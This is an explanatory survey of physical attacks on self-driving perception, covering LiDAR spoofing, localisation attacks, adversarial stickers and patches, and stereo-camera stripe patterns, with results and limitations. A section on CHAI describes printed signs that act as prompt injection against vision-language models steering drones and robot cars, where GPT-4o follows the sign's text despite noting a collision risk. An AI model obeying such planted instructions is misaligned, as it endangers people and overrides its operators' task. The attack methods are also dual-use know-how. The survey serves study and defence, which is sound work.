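These bench tests did not show whether an attacker could keep a laser on a moving car. Earlier tests on moving targets involved speeds of at most 5 km/h and an attacker no more than 15 metres away. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree moves the beam 1.7 metres off target. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that has a wider beam and automatically tracks a LiDAR from up to 110 metres away.

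The moving-vehicle test took place on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. An object detector ran on the LiDAR data, but its output had no effect on the car.

The researchers used high-frequency removal against the Livox Horizon, which has random timing, and a new version of the attack against the Hesai AT128, which has a fingerprint. A faster stream of pulses is more likely to match the fingerprint, but it overheats the laser and weakens the pulses. The new version sends the fast pulses only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser can cool for the rest of the scan. In stationary indoor tests, it removed all the AT128's points in a limited part of the view and 96% of the XT32's, while the older version removed at most about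 20%. Outdoors, it hid a car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

The table shows the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian during the attack at 60 km/h, and the share without an attack.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
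| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Horizon results are strong because the attack hid the pedestrian in nearly every scan until after the car should have begun to brake. A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, plus another 17 metres for every second before braking starts. The attack was no less effective when the car drove faster. But the number of scans is small. At ten scans a second, four drives at 60 km/h produce only about 24 in each 10-metre stretch, so a 96% success rate means the pedestrian was detected roughly once. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues didn't test whether a tracker could have kept following the pedestrian after such a detection.

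The AT128 results are much weaker at close range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack had no visible effect, as the detector missed the pedestrian in about half of the scans with or without it. In the last 10 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian less often under attack, which suggests that the two sets of drives were not fully comparable. The attack on a fingerprinted sensor clearly worked beyond 40 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian in every scan at 60 km/h. The researchers attribute the weaker results at close range to their equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's pulses and so didn't start the attack.

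They also injected a false wall in front of the car while it was travelling at 60 km/h. They used the older VLP-32c LiDAR for this test because the attack needs a predictable scan. The wall contained about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 metres ahead, but only about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. They argue that a self-driving car would have to brake hard, though at this speed they measured only the injected points and did not test whether a car would brake.

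### A vehicle driven by software

Software controlled the vehicle only in a separate test. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c and Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable model the size of an SUV. During a removal attack, it failed to detect the model and drove into it at about 5 km/h, a speed the researchers chose to avoid damage. In the injection test, the vehicle, travelling at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

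These tests show that false LiDAR data can change what a vehicle does, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The sensor was an older model, and the detection software grouped neighbouring points instead of using a neural network. The researchers describe the outcome of each attack but not how many times they repeated it. Together with the 60 km/h measurements, the tests make a crash at road speed plausible, but no vehicle in the study drove itself at that speed under attack.

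The device also needed a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height, because it could turn only from side to side. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues put its cost at $2,300, plus about $10,000 for laboratory equipment, and described the engineering effort as high. Before publishing, they informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies developing self-driving vehicles. One car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate.

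### Making a vehicle misjudge its own position

Self-driving vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. The software shifts and turns the latest scan until it fits a stored map or earlier scans. If *T* is the shift and turn, and *e*(*Tp*ᵢ) is the remaining gap between point *p*ᵢ and its match, the software searches for the *T* that minimises

Σ *e*(*Tp*ᵢ)²

Some LiDAR points matter more than others for locating a vehicle. On a straight street between flat walls, the walls fix the vehicle's position from side to side but not along the street. Only a few features, such as a parked van or a building at the end, fix it in that direction. If an attacker removes those features from the scan, the scan fits almost equally well at many places along the street.

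Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, used this to find where an attack would do the most damage. For each point, they calculated *J*ᵢ, which describes how the gap changes when the vehicle's estimated position and orientation change, and combined the results in a matrix *H* = Σ *J*ᵢᵀ*J*ᵢ. The smallest eigenvalue of *H* measures how firmly the scan constrains the estimate in its weakest direction. When it is close to zero, small changes in the data can move the estimate a long way. The points that constrain the estimate in this direction are the most useful to an attacker, especially if they are close enough together for one laser to cover them.

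In simulation, most locations were fairly safe. Where buildings surrounded the vehicle, the software could still match the points the attack didn't reach. A removal attack from a random location moved the estimated position by 1.1 metres on average, compared with 14.1 metres from a location chosen with this method.

Nagata and colleagues then attacked a ground robot carrying a VLP-32c LiDAR outdoors, from up to 50 metres away, and tested three common localisation programs. Removing points caused average position errors of 4.2, 6.1 and 8.4 metres, and injecting false points caused errors of 2.8, 4.1 and 4.8 metres. On a local road, an error of 0.29 metres is enough for a car to touch the lane line. Injection had been more effective in simulation, but outdoors they could alter only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 rows because synchronising with the sensor was difficult.

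The robot relied on LiDAR alone, without the motion sensors and satellite positioning that many vehicles combine with it. The researchers also limited its LiDAR to a range of 50 metres, which probably left it with fewer landmarks. They suggested fingerprints and motion sensors as defences but did not test either. The errors are large enough to matter if a vehicle has no other way to check its position, but they don't show that a robotaxi would leave its lane.

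### Electromagnetic interference

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on a LiDAR's electronics that use electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. A LiDAR turns faint returning light into small electrical signals, and interference can create similar signals in its wiring. The paper identifies three parts that can malfunction this way, even in sensors that have passed strict tests for electromagnetic compatibility: the circuit that receives the laser light, the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's condition, and the mechanism that steers the beam.

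The defences against lasers may therefore not be enough. A pulse fingerprint helps the LiDAR reject light from another source, but it can't correct a beam that points in the wrong direction. An optical filter that blocks other wavelengths doesn't stop interference that enters through the wiring.

### Sensors that these studies did not cover

Waymo's robotaxis use LiDARs that the company doesn't sell, so Sato and colleagues could not include them in the nine-sensor study. The moving-vehicle study of February 2025 didn't test a robotaxi either, and the researchers note that such vehicles may have countermeasures. Robotaxis also carry cameras and radar, so the vehicle may still detect a pedestrian that an attack hides from one LiDAR.

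The nine sensors also don't include some newer designs. All nine use wavelengths between 860 and 905 nanometres, while some manufacturers use 1,550 nanometres, which is safer for the eye and could allow stronger pulses or more complex fingerprints. Other sensors, instead of timing separate pulses, send out a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily and calculate the distance by comparing the returning light with the light they are sending. To fool such a sensor, an attacker would probably have to imitate the changing frequency as well as time the signal correctly. Sato and colleagues expect these designs to have different weaknesses, but can't tell from their measurements what those are.

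## Experiments with stickers and printed objects

A sticker, unlike a laser, works without the attacker present, but the attacker has less control over it. The attacker designs the pattern on a computer and can't choose the distances and angles from which cameras will later record it.

### What changes between the file and the object

A camera records less of a pattern's detail from farther away, because an object's width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance. If an object one metre wide spans 100 pixels at 10 metres, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide spans 150 pixels at 5 metres, 75 at 10 metres and 25 at 30 metres. A 10-centimetre sticker spans only about 3 pixels at 30 metres, so its finer details merge. Viewing the sign from 45 degrees to one side makes it appear 29% narrower.

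Sunlight, shade and headlights change a printed pattern's brightness and colour. A printer can't produce every colour that a screen can show, and two prints of one file may differ. The camera's processing then alters the picture again and often compresses it. An attacker editing an image file can also change the background, but on a street they can change only the object's surface.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured how well an ordinary attack on image files survives printing. They altered photographs to fool the image classifier Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They did nothing to help the changes survive. Each row of the table covers 102 randomly chosen pictures and shows how often the classifier labelled them correctly.

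| Attack | Largest change to a value | Altered files | Photos of altered printouts | Photos of unaltered printouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| One gradient step | 2/255 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Many small steps | 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Many small steps | 2/255 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% |

At the larger limit, the one-step attack worked as well on printed images as on image files. The many-step attack was almost perfect on files but lost most of its effect in print. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks use subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy.

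Choosing pictures for which the attack had worked best on the file could make it less successful after printing. Another test used only pictures for which the attack on the file had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. The classifier was right about only 5.1% of the photographs with the one-step attack at 16/255, but about 87.5% with the many-step attack. High confidence on a file is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will survive printing.

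They also distorted the image files in one way at a time. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 20% of the attacks, but blur, noise or compression, which degrade fine detail, undid up to 80% to 90% of the attacks built in many steps. They took the photographs in normally lit rooms with the phone pointing almost straight at the page, so the experiment hardly tested the effects of distance and angle.

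*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures and 113 printouts. This time the search used the classifier's responses to photographs of real printouts, which let it correct for the printer's distortions. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases, with changes of at most 16/255. The same images worked poorly when given to the classifier as digital files. Six pictures are a small sample, but the results show that near-invisible changes can still fool a classifier when printed on a flat page if the attacker tunes them to the printing and photographing process.

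### Averaging over many conditions

To make a pattern work from many viewpoints, the attacker can include those viewpoints in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this Expectation over Transformation. Their method looks for the altered object *x*′ that maximises

E[ln *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′))] − λ · E[*d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))]

The original object is *x*, and *y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each *t* is one way the object might appear in the classifier's input, for example turned by 20 degrees, at half size and in dim light. E is the average over many such conditions, drawn at random from a range the attacker chooses. *P* is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original under the same conditions, and λ sets how much that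 difference counts.

Averaging logarithms heavily penalises a pattern for the views in which it fails. For example, a pattern that gives the wrong label a probability of 99% from one viewpoint and 1% from three others has an average logarithm of about −3.5. A pattern that reaches only 60% from all four viewpoints averages about −0.5, so it ranks higher in the search.

The search repeatedly samples new conditions, calculates how the pattern should change to work better in each, and applies the average change. For a solid object, a graphics program simulates these conditions by drawing the object from different angles. Each pixel in the drawing is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, so the search can calculate how to recolour the surface. Qin and colleagues used the same approach for sound, with simulated rooms instead of different viewing angles.

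Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random conditions. On average, Inception v3 gave the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of the conditions. For 3D computer models of ten objects, each tested with 20 chosen wrong labels, the average was 83.4%.

They then made a turtle and a baseball on a colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints. For these objects, the search had also allowed for camera noise and inaccurate printing. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and recognised it in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and recognised it in ten. It had recognised the unaltered prints every time.

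This showed that a change of viewpoint doesn't necessarily defeat an attack. But a wider range of conditions requires a larger change to the object. The attack also required full knowledge of the classifier, and a condition missing from the simulation could still defeat it.

### From spectacle frames to stop signs

Other researchers made strong, visible changes to a small area instead of trying to hide them. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterns on spectacle frames to fool face recognition. Their search for a pattern could alter only the frames, but by any amount. In tests with three wearers and two recognition models, the software mistook the wearer for a chosen other person in 16% to 100% of photographs, depending on the pairing. The test conditions were easy, however, with little variation in pose, distance or light. *Adversarial Examples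 in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, credits the frames and Kurakin and colleagues' printouts with starting the discussion of physical attacks.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown and colleagues, 2017) presented an attack that was no longer tied to a particular object. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) describes the patch as producing a label chosen in advance, whatever else is in the picture and wherever the patch is. In one demonstration, a classifier recognised a banana on a table until someone put the patch beside it, when the label changed to "toaster". This kind of classifier gives the whole picture a single label, so the patch only has to influence the result more than the banana does.

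The best-known test on road signs is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to look like graffiti, and tried to make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Their search minimised

λ‖*M*δ‖ + *N*(δ) + E[*L*(θ, *x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M*δ), *y*)]

The mask *M* restricts the perturbation δ to certain parts of the sign. *N* is a penalty for unprintable colours, adapted from Sharif and colleagues. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to every printable colour, so an exact match makes the product zero. The last term is the average loss for the wrong label *y* over many pictures *x*ᵢ of the sign. *T*ᵢ turns and resizes the stickers to fit each picture. Some of the pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles,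 because simulations may miss physical effects.

Eykholt and colleagues first searched the whole sign for the places where the classifier was most sensitive, using a penalty that favoured changing few places, and put the stickers there. They also tested a poster that covered the entire sign with a fainter pattern.

The table shows how often the classifier gave the label the researchers wanted. In the drive-by tests, a person drove towards the sign while a camera recorded it, and each attempt was one video frame.

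| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test signs | Change to the sign | Stationary camera | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 91% | Poster | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | 91% | Stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 95.7% | Stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

These figures come from attacks on two classifiers that received a cropped picture of the sign, though people often treat the figures as evidence about self-driving cars. The researchers had built both classifiers and knew everything about them. No software had to find the sign in the street scene or control the car.

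### The dispute over distance

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in 2017 that adversarial examples were no concern for object detection in self-driving cars. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), they reasoned that physical conditions change as a car moves, so a pattern that works at one distance may fail at the next, and the car gets many chances to read a sign correctly. They also tested altered road signs on full object detectors and found that the detectors still recognised the signs.

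Cropping makes distance less of a problem for the attacker. It enlarges a distant sign to fill the classifier's input, so the stickers are always about the same size, though blurred. A detector instead receives the whole scene, in which the same sign may cover from 25 to 150 pixels, and proposes many overlapping boxes. To hide the sign, the pattern has to push the score of every box that covers it below the detection threshold, because the sign is still detected if even one box stays above it.

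Researchers responded with attacks designed for detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to YOLO by reducing the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the picture, averaged over different positions and sizes. Outdoors, YOLO missed the stop sign in 72.5% of video frames with a poster and 63.5% with stickers. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) adapted Expectation over Transformation to Faster R-CNN.

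Lu and colleagues were right about the attacks that existed when they wrote, but wrong to expect that distance would protect detectors in general. Their point that a car has repeated chances to detect a sign still stands. If YOLO misses a sign in 63.5% of frames, it would still detect it in about 20 of the 54 frames in the last 30 metres at 25 miles an hour. One detection could be enough if the car's software stores the signs it detects. Researchers have since tried the same sticker methods on production cars, and others have put patterns on road surfaces to mislead lane-keeping software.

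More recent attacks cover a whole vehicle. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) matches a car's paintwork to its surroundings to make the pattern look less suspicious to people. The camouflage also worked in physical tests and on detectors that weren't used to design it. But the method edits flat pictures and doesn't model the car's shape, its materials or changes in viewpoint, which Athalye and colleagues included nine years earlier.

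### Patterns worn by people

People are harder to disguise than signs because they vary in build, pose and clothing. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a patch to hide a person from YOLOv2. They optimised it on photographs of many different people and printed it on a card to hold in front of the body. A person who turned away or held the card too far to one side became detectable again.

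Unlike a flat card, a shirt wrinkles when its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-Shirt!*, therefore recorded how a printed grid distorted on a moving person and included those distortions in the average. Their shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 57% of the time in physical tests and 74% in digital ones, compared with 18% for the best earlier physical method. Modelling the cloth clearly helped, but YOLOv2 still detected the wearer much of the time. YOLOv2 dates from 2016, so these rates may not apply to the detectors in today's cameras.

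### Printed text that a model obeys

All these patterns work because a trained model responds to textures that mean nothing to a person. Some experimental robots and driving systems use a multimodal model, also called a vision-language model, to decide what to do next. These models can read, so they may also treat words on a sign as an instruction.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, added a sign to each picture in three tasks and counted how often the model gave the answer they wanted. In DriveLM, a driving system, the model answers questions about pictures from six cameras and then chooses an action such as braking or turning. In the two drone tasks, the model picks a roof for an emergency landing or checks whether a car matches a description.

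A second language model proposed short phrases for the sign, and the researchers recorded which ones worked. They then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours across several pictures at once. This black-box attack still required querying the target model and knowing the instructions its operator had given it.

The sign succeeded against DriveLM running on GPT-4o 81.8% of the time on the pictures used in the search. The paper reports 68.1% for the landing task and 95.5% for the car search in its introduction, but 72.8% and 92.0% in its detailed results. The table compares GPT-4o with InternVL, a smaller open model, first on pictures the search had not used and then in the test with a small robot car.

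| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone car search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so its last column overstates the sign's effect. In DriveLM, for example, the sign added only 18 points. A model's ability to read probably matters, since Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates on new pictures to its better text recognition. If so, making a model better at reading could also make it easier to attack with signs.

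Most of these tests were digital. The DriveLM pictures showed real streets, but the researchers added the signs by computer. The drone pictures were simulated. In a closed-loop landing simulation, a sign diverted the drone to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs. For the robot test, the researchers printed the signs and placed another small vehicle in the robot's way. They photographed this scene in different positions and light and scored the model's commands, so the rates don't measure collisions.

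GPT-4o perceived the scene correctly but gave the sign's text too much weight, which distinguishes this attack from one that uses an optimised texture. In its explanations, the model correctly described the vehicle ahead, read the sign and mentioned the risk of a collision, yet it still told the robot to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task, poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and well-chosen words in optimised colours 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples with DriveLM, so a passer-by may not understand the instructions on them.

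A conventional optimised patch did much worse in the landing task, succeeding 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. This comparison is rough because the patch test used a third model, LLaVA.

As with the turtle, averaging over many views made the attack more reliable. A sign designed for a single picture succeeded 84.4% of the time on that picture but 48.4% on new ones. The shared sign's success rate fell only from 72.8% to 71.4%.

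None of the tests involved a commercially available car. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may respond differently. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the researchers, expects robots that interact naturally with people to rely on vision-language models, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. Such robots can't ignore all text, since they may need to obey a worker's sign at a construction site.

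### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Repeating patterns can cause errors even in software that doesn't use a trained model. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and software estimates distance from how far each point shifts between the two pictures. The distance is

*Z* = *fB*/*s*

where *B* is the gap between the lenses, *s* is the shift in pixels and *f* is the focal length, also in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

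To find the shift, the software looks for the same detail in both pictures. If an object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 20 or 40 pixels matches almost as well as the correct 30. A match at 20 would put the object at 15 metres, and a match at 40 at 7.5 metres. Driving closer doesn't resolve the ambiguity. At 5 metres, the correct shift and the stripe spacing have both doubled, so the false distances are still 50% too long or 25% too short.

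Researchers from Florida and two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, traditional algorithms and trained models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system of the vehicle behind measured part of the car as closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. The university's account gives no success rates or error sizes. The researchers will present the full study at a computer security conference in November 2026.

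According to the same account, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. But Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) had found in *DepthVanish* that simply repeating a pattern on a small patch barely worked. The software estimated that an object 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres. Earlier attacks had repeated a pattern across the entire picture. Software can often use the surroundings of a small patch to choose the right match, which may explain the difference. Patches with gaps between the repeated elements were more effective and also misled a commercial depth camera. Whether plain stripes are enough may therefore depend on the software and the pattern's position.

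*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched among types of pattern instead of adjusting individual pixels, and also arrived at repeated blocks. The researchers tested the patch with cameras on a ground vehicle that drove up to it. Optimised textures can mislead stereo systems too, but they have to work in both camera views. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a texture covering a whole object had little effect on the estimated distance when the search ignored the relationship between the two views. Its effect also carried over less well to models that refine their estimate in repeated steps.

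An attacker who uses stripes needs to know much less about the target than one who designs a texture, because the ambiguity comes from the geometry of the two pictures. Retraining a sign classifier might make an old sticker useless, but switching to a different stereo model leaves the same false matches possible. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that the same errors can also happen without an attacker, and an ordinary fence has the kind of regular pattern that causes them.

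## Tests of whether a misreading changes how a vehicle drives

A car may stop at a stop sign even if its detector missed the sign in most frames. Some researchers therefore test whether an attack makes a car run the sign, leave its lane or hit something.

### Why a wrong frame may do nothing

A tracker typically starts to follow an object once the detector finds it in a few consecutive frames, and drops it only after a run of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, a study of attacks that hide stop signs, gives settings from several systems. Autoware.ai drops an object after five misses in a row, while one research tracker requires 40, or two seconds at 20 frames a second. If an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance that it hides the sign in all of the next five frames is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For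 the next 40 frames, it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

An error also has to happen at the right distance to affect how the car drives. A car moving at speed *v* and braking at a rate *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At 35 miles an hour, that is about 20 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²) and 36 metres with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²). If the car gets closer to the sign than its braking distance without slowing down, it can't stop in time even if it then detects the sign. Hiding the sign at very long range changes nothing, because the detector would miss it anyway.

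Steering errors build up slowly because the car limits how fast its steering can change. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated that one bad camera frame would move a car travelling at 45 miles an hour sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrived, even if the software commanded a 90-degree turn. The car must move 73.5 centimetres to leave a highway lane, so the attack has to keep working over many consecutive frames.

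A map, another sensor or the planner may also override the error. For example, the planner may ignore an object that has a low confidence score or isn't in the car's path.

### Closed-loop tests

Recorded footage can't show the full effect of an attack, because it stays the same whatever the driving software decides. If a false lane line pulls a car to the left, the camera's next picture should show the road from farther left. In a closed-loop simulation, a program draws the camera's view, and the driving software responds with steering and braking commands. The program then calculates how the car moves and draws the next view. Researchers run the simulation many times and count how often the car crashes or runs a stop sign.

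A simulated image of a printed pattern may not match what a real camera records. To address this, researchers can measure how often a detector misses the real object, then delete the same share of detections during a simulated drive. They can also feed false perception results into a real car and observe how its steering, brakes and safety features respond. Both methods test only part of the process from the printed pattern to the car's movement.

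### A dirty patch on the road

Lane centring is a driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. Sato and colleagues attacked this feature in OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. They used a patch on the road that looked like an ordinary repair with white stains. The patch had to make the car leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard.

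Averaging over random viewpoints, as in Expectation over Transformation, suits this task poorly because each frame depends on how the car steered during earlier ones. The researchers therefore used a model of the car's motion to shift and turn recorded images to show what the camera would record as the car drifted. The part of the software that computes the steering angle isn't differentiable, so they searched for a patch that would bend the detected lane lines instead. With a 12-metre patch, this method succeeded in 66% of scenarios and ordinary averaging in none. With a 36-metre patch, the rates were 100% and 50%.

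The table shows the four main tests.

| Test | What was real | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | The road footage | Car left its lane in time in 97.5–100% of scenarios |
| Model road at 1:12 scale | The printed patch and the camera | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, against a planned 23.4° |
| Driving simulator | The driving software | Collision in every run, from 18 starting positions |
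| Toyota Camry at about 28 mph | The car and its safety features | Collision in 10 of 10 runs, against 0 of 10 without the attack |

Together, these tests are strong evidence that a patch could cause a crash, but no full-size car drove over a printed one. In the Camry test, the researchers replaced the lane detector's output with false data from the simulator. The simulated patch was 70 metres long, compared with 24 to 36 metres in the main tests on recorded drives, so a shorter, more practical patch might have caused fewer collisions. The model road was also dimly lit, with a brightest setting of 1,210 lux, little more than a hundredth of direct sunlight.

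The Camry's safety features did not prevent any of the collisions. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane lines. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota set the braking to activate only when a crash is extremely likely. The obstacles were cardboard boxes, which reflect radar weakly, so the car might have braked for a truck or a concrete barrier.

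All the tests used OpenPilot software from about 2019. Patches designed for one version of its lane detector worked on other versions 63% of the time on average. The researchers could not test Tesla's or General Motors' systems, whose software isn't public.

### Stop signs that the car still obeys

Stop-sign attacks that worked well against the detector had no effect on the car's driving at first. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* tested Eykholt and colleagues' stickers and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. The researchers printed full-size signs and filmed them from a vehicle's direction of travel, between 45 and 4 metres away. They measured how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine stretches of the approach. They then simulated a car driven by a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and OpenPilot's speed control, and randomly deleted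 detections at the measured rates.

The attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector. Yet the car never ran the sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. In the test of SIB against YOLOv3 at 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from the sign.

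The 71.2% figure also overstates the stickers' effect. It is an average over all nine stretches, and this detector, YOLOv2, could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the unaltered sign was about 66%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks to take account of driving, an approach they call SysAdv. Earlier attacks treated every apparent size of the sign as equally likely. But an approaching car spends far more frames at a distance, where the sign looks small, than close up. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* spans *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If the car travels at speed *v* and the camera records η frames a second, the number of frames for each extra pixel of width is

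η*fL*/(*vs*²)

A sign appears at twice a given width in a quarter as many frames. SysAdv uses these proportions in its search and concentrates on distances from the farthest point at which the detector can normally find the sign down to the car's braking distance.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, SysAdv | Drives past the sign, original | Drives past the sign, SysAdv |
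|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in fewer frames than the original stickers did on YOLOv2, but at 35 miles an hour it made the car run the sign every time. The distance at which a detector fails matters more than its average failure rate. Speed helps the attacker because a faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the stickers work best. The 10% result at 25 miles an hour required adjusting the pattern further.

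The result for the original attacks also depends on the car's settings. When the researchers varied the tracker and the braking rate at 35 miles an hour, the original FTE attack made the car run the stop sign in up to half of the runs with gentle braking, but in none with hard braking. Another earlier attack, the T-shirt pattern by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, caused collisions with a pedestrian in 47% of simulated runs on average even in its original form, and redesigning it raised this to 82%. The researchers had used a computer to add the pattern to video of pedestrians.

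Ten runs are too few to rule out an occasional failure. If the true failure rate were one in four, ten runs without a violation would still happen about 6% of the time. Deleting detections at random is also unrealistic, since real misses tend to cluster, which could make it easier for an attack to outlast the tracker. On the other hand, the simulated car had no LiDAR to check the camera against and no long-term memory for signs, which some production cars have. The attacks also required white-box knowledge of the detector.

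### Diverting a car without a crash

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack meant to send a car to the wrong place while it keeps driving normally. In the system, called JackZebra, an attacker's vehicle drives in front of the victim's car and shows patterns on a rear screen. Each pattern pushes the victim's driving model towards a particular action, such as a left turn of a certain sharpness. A camera beside the screen records the response, and the system changes the pattern if the victim's car turns too little or too much.

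JackZebra therefore has its own control loop, which corrects errors that a fixed sticker could not. To prepare the patterns for difficult conditions, it alternates between making the background and navigation data as unfavorable to the attack as possible and improving the pattern for that case. Expectation over Transformation instead looks for a pattern that works well on average.

Sun and colleagues tested whether patterns designed by an attacker could divert a car to a destination the attacker chose. They used two driving models that rely mainly on a camera and turn its images almost directly into a planned path. In simulation, the victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. They also ran a physical test with a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle. The attacker needs the driving model or a similar one to design the patterns, and has to stay in front of the victim throughout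 the journey. A robotaxi operator could notice the diversion by comparing the car's position with its planned route.

### How software combines a camera with a LiDAR

The vehicles attacked in JackZebra relied mainly on their cameras, and the simulated car in the stop-sign study used only camera detections. Many self-driving vehicles also carry LiDAR. To compare data from the two sensors, the software has to work out where each LiDAR point belongs in the camera image. If the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, a point *x* metres to the side and *z* metres ahead appears *fx*/*z* pixels to that side of the image's centre. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 100 pixels to the right of centre.

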